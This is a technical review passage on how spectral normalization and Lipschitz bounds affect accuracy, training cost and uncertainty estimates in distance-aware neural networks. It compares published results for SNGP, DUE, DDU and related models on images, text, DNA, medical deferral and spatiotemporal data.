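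The rule gives up as much accuracy as the researcher is willing to tolerate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe c = 3 as the lowest value that does not significantly affect accuracy, but DUE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.6%, compared with 96.0% for SNGP and 96.2% for a standard Wide ResNet. DUE therefore makes 16% more errors than the standard network. This gap is about fifteen times its standard error, so it is not due to chance, though some of it may come from DUE's Gaussian process rather than the norm bound.

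### Accuracy with loose bounds

The ablation by Liu and colleagues separates the two causes because it adds normalization without changing the output layer. The last two rows of the table are for the language model BERT, which sorts users' requests into 150 types.

| Task | Output layer | Accuracy without normalization | Accuracy with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 95.8% | 96.0% |
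| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian process | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian process | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Requests | Softmax | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| Requests | Gaussian process | 95.9% | 96.6% |

On images, the differences in accuracy are no larger than the variation between runs. Postels and colleagues found the same with a 50-layer network. The accuracy of their DDU model, a normalized softmax classifier, was within 0.2 percentage points of the plain network's on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

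The results for BERT are less consistent. Normalization lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with a softmax layer and raised it by 0.7 points with a Gaussian process, and both changes far exceed the reported spread of about 0.1. Liu and colleagues recommend bounds below 1 for BERT's dense layers, which also makes a real effect on accuracy more plausible here than in the Wide ResNet. But because the effect changes sign with the output layer, branches that are too close to the identity can't be its only cause.

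In image networks, batch normalization can undo the rescaling of most convolutions, so an SNGP Wide ResNet can compute nearly the same functions at c = 0.9 as at c = 6. If its accuracy falls as c decreases, the more likely reason is that training has more trouble finding a good function, not that the network can no longer represent one. Accuracy measured at c = 0.9 would therefore show how much accuracy is lost by making the network contractive only if the bound also covered batch normalization.

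### Accuracy with bounds below 1

The invertible residual networks of Behrmann and colleagues are better evidence, because batch normalization could not undo their constraint. A bound of 0.9 barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a bound of 0.5 reduced it by 2.0 points there and by 5.5 points on CIFAR-100.

Even c = 0.5 gives only a weak guarantee. The lower constant is then about 0.005, so the theorem allows an all-black and an all-white image to have a kernel similarity of 0.96. Keeping their similarity below 0.01 requires raising the lower constant to about 0.055, which with 39 blocks of three convolutions means a c of at most about 0.41. Behrmann and colleagues tested no value that low. Error rates rose faster with each reduction in c, so such a value would probably increase them more than c = 0.5 did.

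The drop in accuracy also depends on the architecture. When Wang and colleagues trained a version of SNGP without batch normalization, tightening c from 0.95 to 0.35 lowered accuracy by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. BiLipNet, with the same certified bounds, lost only 2 points on CIFAR-10 and gained 3 on CIFAR-100. Much of the drop in SNGP therefore seems to come from how the network meets the bounds, and a better construction could avoid it.

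### Evidence from robust classifiers and transformers

Researchers in certified robustness have more experience with tight bounds. In their review, Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers all have an upper constant of 1, by far the most common design. If such a network separates two classes by the sign of a single score, the size of the score can't exceed the input's distance from the decision boundary. An image 0.5 units from the boundary has a score of at most 0.5, so the logistic function gives its predicted class a probability of at most 62%.

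Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise this probability to 99.3%. It would also raise the upper constant to 10 and leave the certified radius unchanged, because the certificate divides the gap between scores by that constant. Making the gaps large compared with the network's steepest slope is harder. Brau and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not optimize for this, so robust networks need training that pushes the boundary away from the data.

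An uncertainty-aware classifier does not need such large gaps. SNGP also does not bound the norm of its output weights, so they can turn small feature differences into large differences between class scores. The part of the accuracy loss that comes from certifying a large radius therefore does not apply to such classifiers.

Loose certificates are also a problem for distance-aware networks, because spectral normalization relies on the product of the layers' constants, which Brau and colleagues also consider too pessimistic. Better layer designs for robust networks could therefore help distance-aware networks too.

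Robust networks can't provide evidence about the drawbacks of enforcing a lower bi-Lipschitz constant, because their certificates don't require one. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only ensures that it stays wrong for nearby inputs. A robust classifier can therefore have a strong certificate for an unfamiliar image that it confidently misclassifies.

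Kim and colleagues found that transformers with contractive layers predicted text less well than those with the same number of standard layers. Doubling the number of contractive layers made up most of the difference but increased computing time. This fits the calculation with cats and dogs, in which a tighter bound requires more blocks for the same separation.

### Regularization strength and uncertainty

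A stronger constraint might justify some loss of accuracy if it reliably improved the uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues tested whether it does by varying the regularization strength of DUQ and three other models on rotated MNIST digits. The table gives the correlation between that strength and how well each model's uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Regularizer | Correlation | Rank correlation |
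|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Two-sided gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction of the input from the features | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Only MIR, which has no Lipschitz constraint, clearly benefits from stronger regularization. For DUQ, the best penalty weight in the search was zero.

DDU and SNGP use the same constraint, but their correlations have opposite signs. A smaller c means stronger regularization, so if the calculation used c itself, both signs would be reversed but still opposite. The search covered eleven values of c. If each counts as one data point, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so both results may be mostly noise.

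For OOD detection, Postels and colleagues also found that the strength of Lipschitz regularization had no clear effect. They suggest that this is because the constraint preserves Euclidean distance, which means little for images. That may be true, but a simpler limitation is that the network was a plain stack of three dense hidden ReLU layers, without skip connections to provide a lower constant at any value of c. Another is that c ranged from 1 to 15, and the highest values may rarely have required any rescaling. The study is good evidence that adjusting a loose bound does not reliably improve uncertainty, but it does not test contractive residual networks.

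The choice of uncertainty score mattered far more. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SNGP's uncertainty separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.782 for a plain softmax network and 0.673 for DDU. Postels and colleagues attribute DDU's low score to its use of feature density, which ignores the predicted probabilities. An image can have unusual features and still be easy to classify, so density predicts errors poorly even when it detects unfamiliar inputs well.

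### Training stability

With a loose bound, spectral normalization seems to cause few failed runs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUE with the original Wide ResNet's learning rate, dropout rate and optimiser, and needed no further tuning. Earlier models of this type required a pre-training phase, and one required different learning rates for different parts of the model. Postels and colleagues successfully trained SNGP and DDU on CIFAR-100 and semantic segmentation, the two tasks on which DUQ failed to converge.

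Successful training does not ensure consistent uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues measured how much the AUROC for detecting SVHN images varied over five training runs:

| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.846 ± 0.010 |
| SNGP | 0.925 ± 0.020 | 0.795 ± 0.112 |
| DDU | 0.663 ± 0.073 | 0.809 ± 0.056 |
| MIR | 0.916 ± 0.025 | 0.809 ± 0.031 |

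With a standard deviation of 0.112, one SNGP network can easily score 0.70 and the next 0.90. Normalization is probably not the only cause, since MIR does not use it and also varied much more than dropout. Both the spread and the scores also depend on the implementation. Liu and colleagues report a spread of only 0.019 for SNGP on the same pair of datasets, and Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.979 for DDU trained on CIFAR-10, far above the 0.663 in this table. Anyone who uses these methods should train several networks before trusting a detection score.

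These comparisons provide little evidence about sensitivity to the learning rate. Postels and colleagues trained SNGP on MNIST with plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.05, and DDU with the Adam optimiser at 0.001, so the models differ in more than their constraint. In principle, a high learning rate should make a tight bound harder to maintain because the weights change more at each step. The vector stored from the last power iteration is then a worse starting point, and the estimated norm is more likely to be too low. This hardly matters at c = 6, but at c = 0.97 it could make a branch expansive without visibly affecting the loss.

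Tight bounds can also make training itself harder, as Smith and colleagues found when they constrained batch normalization.

### Training time

Spectral normalization should add very little arithmetic. Liu and colleagues describe the computation for a power iteration as proportional to the sum of the layer widths, which is too low, because multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication per weight. For a dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each iteration needs two such products of a million multiplications each. Training the layer on a batch of 128 examples takes about 384 such products, 128 for the forward pass and 256 for the backward pass, so one power iteration per step adds only about 0.5%.

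The measured increases are larger and vary widely:

| Comparison | Time without normalization | Time with normalization | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Wide ResNet and DUE, one pass through CIFAR-10 (van Amersfoort and colleagues) | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 47 s | 1.04 |
| Softmax network and DDU, per image (Postels and colleagues) | 1.14 ms | 2.26 ms | 1.98 |
| Softmax network and SNGP, per image (Postels and colleagues) | 1.14 ms | 2.47 ms | 2.17 |
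| Invertible residual network, one batch (Behrmann and colleagues) | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 |

The time in the first row includes DUE's Gaussian process, so normalization alone may account for less than the extra four seconds. In the second row, nearly all the extra time should come from normalization, because DDU fits its density model only after training. The increase per image is 0.08 ms for DUE and 1.12 ms for DDU, a fourteenfold difference, even though the two models constrain their networks in much the same way.

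Software and hardware probably explain most of this gap. A graphics processor works efficiently on large batches, but power iteration processes one small array per layer, and each product depends on the result of the one before it. The processor can spend more time starting these operations than computing them. Normalization also takes the same amount of computation at every step regardless of batch size, so it adds proportionally more when batches are small. With batches of four images, which Postels and colleagues used for semantic segmentation, the same count of products gives an increase of 17%.

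After training, the weights no longer change, so the software can rescale them once and store the result. Normalization then adds nothing to prediction time, although the output layer still does. Postels and colleagues measured 0.36 ms per image for a softmax network, 0.44 ms for SNGP, 0.49 ms for DDU and 5.17 ms for Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes. At the softmax network's speed, an ensemble of five would need about 1.8 ms, so a normalized model can make predictions much faster even if its training takes twice as long.

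## Studies on text, genomes, regression and medical decisions

In SNGP, spectral normalization improved OOD detection more on text than on images. But the text model had a norm bound on only one layer, which had no skip connection, so the residual-block theorem can't explain the gain. Studies of DNA, climate data and medical treatment also report good results for constrained models, though not all of them test the constraint separately.

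### Requests that a chatbot cannot handle

A chatbot that books flights and checks the weather has to recognise when a request falls outside its services. Liu and colleagues trained the language model BERT on CLINC, a dataset with 150 training sentences for each of 150 types of request. They tested whether it was more uncertain about 1,500 requests of other types than about requests of the types it was trained on. The table gives averages over ten runs.

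| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| Normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| Both (SNGP) | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| Ensemble of ten plain networks | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 0.862 |

This experiment isolates the effect of the constraint. With the Gaussian process, normalization raised the AUROC by 0.028, whereas the changes in the corresponding image ablations against SVHN were −0.004 and +0.011. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across runs, the 0.028 gain is about six standard errors. Without the Gaussian process, normalization raised the AUROC by 0.025 but lowered the AUPR by 0.024.

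The drop in calibration error from 0.075 to 0.014 is less reliable evidence. Calibration depends on the kernel's amplitude, and Liu and colleagues list a single amplitude for this dataset. If they chose it for SNGP, the version with only the Gaussian process was at a disadvantage. They found that the amplitude has little effect on OOD detection, so this problem should affect the AUROCs less.

Liu and colleagues normalized only BERT's pooler, with a norm bound of 0.95, and left the transformer layers unconstrained. Those layers produce a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The pooler multiplies the vector of a special first token by a square matrix and applies tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues think the transformer layers preserve distances well enough because BERT learned to fill in hidden words during pre-training, and they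 warn that constraining these layers could harm accuracy and calibration. They don't measure the distances, and the architecture doesn't guarantee an upper Lipschitz constant, because standard attention has no global one.

Because the pooler has no skip connection, its norm bound guarantees an upper constant of 0.95 but no lower one. It is unclear why the bound helped, but it may have kept the inputs to tanh away from the regions where the function is nearly flat. For example, tanh turns 3 and 5 into 0.995 and 0.9999, which are almost the same. If smaller weights reduce these inputs to 0.6 and 1, the outputs are 0.54 and 0.76. If so, the bound would reduce feature collapse, though not in the way the theorem describes.

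### Distance between sentences

Distance is harder to define for text than for images. BERT receives a list of token numbers, but these are only labels, so token 2,000 need not be closer in meaning to token 2,001 than to token 9,000. One option is edit distance, the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sentence into the other. Another is the Euclidean distance between the two sentences after BERT's first layer has turned each token and its position into a vector.

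These two distances can differ widely. Adding "please" to the start of a request is a single edit, but it shifts every later word by one position and so changes the whole list of vectors. Neither distance measures similarity of meaning, which is what Liu and colleagues want the features to preserve.

The inputs in this experiment have at most 32 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they form a finite set, and a positive lower constant is a weak condition on a finite set.

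### DNA from unknown bacteria

Euclidean distance can also misrepresent how similar two DNA sequences are. The usual encoding turns each letter into four numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0, so two sequences that differ at k positions are √(2k) apart. Removing the first letter of ACGTACGT and adding an A at the end gives CGTACGTA. The two sequences share a stretch of seven letters, but they differ at all eight positions, so their distance is 4, the largest possible for eight letters.

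Liu and colleagues trained a network to classify sequences from ten classes of bacteria. The OOD data came from 60 classes discovered later. This setup imitates real samples, in which roughly 60% to 80% of the sequences can come from unknown classes. The results are again averages over ten runs.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.4% | 0.049 | 0.640 |
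| Normalization only | 85.6% | 0.025 | 0.658 |
| Gaussian process only | 85.2% | 0.041 | 0.654 |
| Both (SNGP) | 85.7% | 0.019 | 0.672 |
| Ensemble of five plain networks | 87.2% | 0.014 | 0.671 |

This experiment also isolates the effect of the constraint. Normalization raised the AUROC by 0.018 with either output layer and improved accuracy and calibration. However, the network has one convolution, a max-pooling layer and a dense layer, with no skip connections and a norm bound of 10. This design doesn't guarantee a lower bi-Lipschitz constant, so the gains more likely come from smoothness or ordinary regularization. Detection remains poor even with SNGP, which gives a sequence from an unknown class a lower uncertainty score than one from a known class in about a third of pairs.

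### Referring patients to an expert

The effect of a treatment on a patient is the difference between the expected outcomes with and without it. A model can estimate this effect reliably only if its training data include similar patients who received the treatment and similar patients who did not. If either group is missing, the model should be uncertain and an expert should decide.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUE on each patient's measurements and a 0 or 1 indicating treatment. They estimated the treatment effect by predicting the outcome for both values and subtracting. Their uncertainty score was the variance of this difference, which depends on how strongly the two predictions vary together. If each prediction has a variance of 4 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 − 2 × 3.6 = 0.8. Treating the predictions as independent would give 8.

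The data describe about 750 children from the Infant Health and Development Program. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same child, so the benchmark simulates them, which makes the true effect known. In a harder version, the test children differ systematically from the training children (covariate shift). Van Amersfoort and colleagues deferred 50% of the children in the harder version and 10% in the original, either at random or in order of uncertainty. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the remaining children.

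| Model | Shifted data, random | Shifted data, by uncertainty | Original data, random | Original data, by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| TARNet with Monte Carlo dropout | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| DKLITE | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.74 | 1.34 |

TARNet is a standard neural network for estimating treatment effects, and DKLITE, like DUE, applies a Gaussian process to learned features. DUE had the lowest error in every column, but some of its lead comes from better predictions. The random deferral columns measure only prediction accuracy, because random deferral ignores uncertainty.

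The relative reduction in error is a better measure of the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Compared with random deferral, deferring based on DUE's uncertainty reduced the error by 36% on the shifted data and 47% on the original data. For TARNet with dropout, the reductions were 45% and 31%. DUE therefore had no clear advantage in choosing whom to defer under covariate shift, where distance awareness should matter most. The comparison isn't entirely fair to DUE, because deferral can help more when a model's errors are larger.

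This experiment does not test DUE without spectral normalization or without skip connections, so it does not isolate the effect of the constraint. Such a test would have been informative because each child has only about 25 measurements and the network need not reduce the number of dimensions. The error also excludes the deferred patients, so the results do not depend on how well the experts did.

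### A Gaussian process with thousands of outputs

Jiang and colleagues use a normalized residual network in a 2026 model that predicts many related quantities at once, such as the monthly temperature at thousands of locations. The model combines a learned vector for each location with the month and passes the result through the network. A kernel then uses the distance between two output vectors to set how much a measurement at one place and time influences the prediction for another. If the network gives unrelated measurements the same output vector, the model treats them as the same.

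Jiang and colleagues compared the full model with one that had no normalization and one that replaced the network with the identity map. They report the negative log-likelihood, averaged over ten trials. It is lower when the model assigns a higher probability density to the true values, and it can be below zero.

| Data | No network | Network without normalization | Network with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
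| Brain signals (EEG) | 1.153 | 4.109 | 0.814 |
| Forces in a robot arm | −0.336 | 0.112 | −0.485 |
| Air temperature, random gaps | −1.554 | −1.401 | −1.564 |
| Air temperature, missing blocks | −1.474 | −0.895 | −1.503 |
| Sea temperature at new locations | −0.420 | −0.400 | −0.439 |

The last two columns show the effect of normalization alone. It improved the average on all five tasks and made the results more consistent. For the robot arm, the standard deviation across trials fell from 0.86 to 0.01. The smallest improvement, for sea temperature, is only about 1.5 standard errors and may be due to chance.

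However, the model also did better on every task with no network than with an unnormalized one. Removing the network gave between 51% and 95% of the improvement that normalizing it did. Much of the benefit of normalization in this model therefore seems to come from preventing the network from making the results worse.

The best norm bound depended on the data. For brain signals, it was 0.005, the middle of three values tested. With five residual blocks of equal width and branch constants of 0.005, the theorem guarantees a lower constant of 0.975 and an upper constant of 1.025. This guarantee is far stronger than the one for image classifiers with bounds of 3 to 9, but such a small bound keeps the network very close to the identity map. For the robot arm, the best bound was 1, where the guaranteed lower constant is zero. Loosening it to 1.5 made little difference, while tightening it to 0.1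 made predictions worse.

These results are mainly evidence about generalization. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that likelihood on ordinary test data is not a useful measure of feature collapse, because it does not show how uncertain the model is about unfamiliar inputs. The tests with missing blocks and new locations come closer to measuring that uncertainty, but the model still predicts the same kind of quantity in the same region.

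### A vision transformer with a constrained head

*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues, 2026) applies spectral normalization only to the layers it adds to a pretrained vision transformer. These layers form a head with two weight matrices and a ReLU between them. Each weight has a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. To make a prediction, the model draws 50 sets of weights, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation of the predicted class probability across the draws.

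Normalization divides the mean and standard deviation of every weight in a layer by the same number, which gives the head an upper constant of about 1. Schäfer and colleagues call the whole model bi-Lipschitz, but they acknowledge that they enforce only this upper constant. They assume that pre-training has prevented collapse in the transformer, which would then provide the lower constant. If this assumption is wrong and the transformer maps two different inputs to the same features, the head can't tell them apart.

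Schäfer and colleagues also expect the uncertainty to grow with distance from the training data, but random weights do not ensure this. Suppose a layer computes a weighted sum of two features, and each weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 0.1 times the length of the feature vector. This standard deviation is 0.5 for both (3, 4) and (4, −3), even if all the training features are near (3, 4).

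Comparing this model with an otherwise identical one without normalization isolates the effect of the upper constant. Schäfer and colleagues used four sets of medical and industrial images and swapped labels between similar images until 15% were wrong. Accuracy fell from 97.7% in both models to 91.2% with normalization and 90.7% without it. This half-point difference is small compared with the spread of about 3 points across datasets and runs. On corrupted images, the two models had almost the same accuracy and confidence, but normalization made the uncertainty more consistent between runs and datasets. These tests did not include images from unknown classes.

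A distance score was better than the head's uncertainty at finding the wrong labels. It compares each image's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the feature space of an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50. For labels swapped between similar images, its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the head's uncertainty. For random label errors, the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. Distances between pretrained features can therefore be useful without a norm bound, at least for familiar images.

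### Reading features from an earlier layer

Instead of assuming that the final features of a trained network preserve enough information, Jimenez and Katzfuss look for an earlier layer that does. An earlier layer can retain differences that the final features have lost. Their method, probabilistic skip connections, leaves the network's weights unchanged and works as follows:

1. At each layer, measure the share of feature variance that lies within classes, and the accuracy of assigning held-out images to the nearest class average.
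2. Among the layers with a within-class share above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If its share is very close to 0.2, also use the layer on the other side of the cutoff.
3. Compress the chosen features to a shorter vector, checking that neither measurement changes much.
4. Fit one Gaussian distribution per class to the compressed features to detect OOD inputs, and a Bayesian linear classifier to predict the class.

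For example, if one class has features −1.5 and −0.5 and the other has 0.5 and 1.5, the variance within each class is 0.25 and the total variance is 1.25, so the within-class share is 0.2. If the features are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, the share is about 0.01, which counts as collapse under this method.

A toy experiment by Jimenez and Katzfuss supports using an earlier layer. The label depended only on the sign of the first of two coordinates, and they changed the second coordinate of a training point. The network's final features separated the original and changed points under a tight norm bound but collapsed them under a looser one. Even with the looser bound, an earlier layer kept the points apart.

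Jimenez and Katzfuss took a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the method with retraining the network using spectral normalization. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Network | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.0% | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| Retrained with normalization | 96.0% | 0.153 | 0.022 |
| Plain, with a probabilistic skip connection | 95.8% | 0.136 | 0.005 |

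The new output layer improved calibration but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The improvement may not come from the choice of layer, because the new layer is also a Bayesian classifier, while the other two networks use ordinary softmax outputs. Fitting the same Bayesian classifier to the final features would separate the two effects.

They tested OOD detection by training on Dirty-MNIST, the mixture of clear and ambiguous digits from the DDU experiments, and using FashionMNIST as the OOD data. An 18-layer residual network had an AUROC of 0.99 in all three versions, so this test could not distinguish them. For VGG-16, which has no skip connections, using an earlier layer raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00. It also made the network slightly worse at distinguishing ambiguous digits from clear ones, lowering the AUROC for that task from 0.98 to 0.95.

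The method avoids retraining, but it needs access to the network's internal layers and to training data for fitting the new models. It doesn't provide a lower Lipschitz bound, and it selects the layer using only familiar images, so that layer may still collapse unfamiliar ones. Compression can also discard directions in which only unfamiliar inputs vary.
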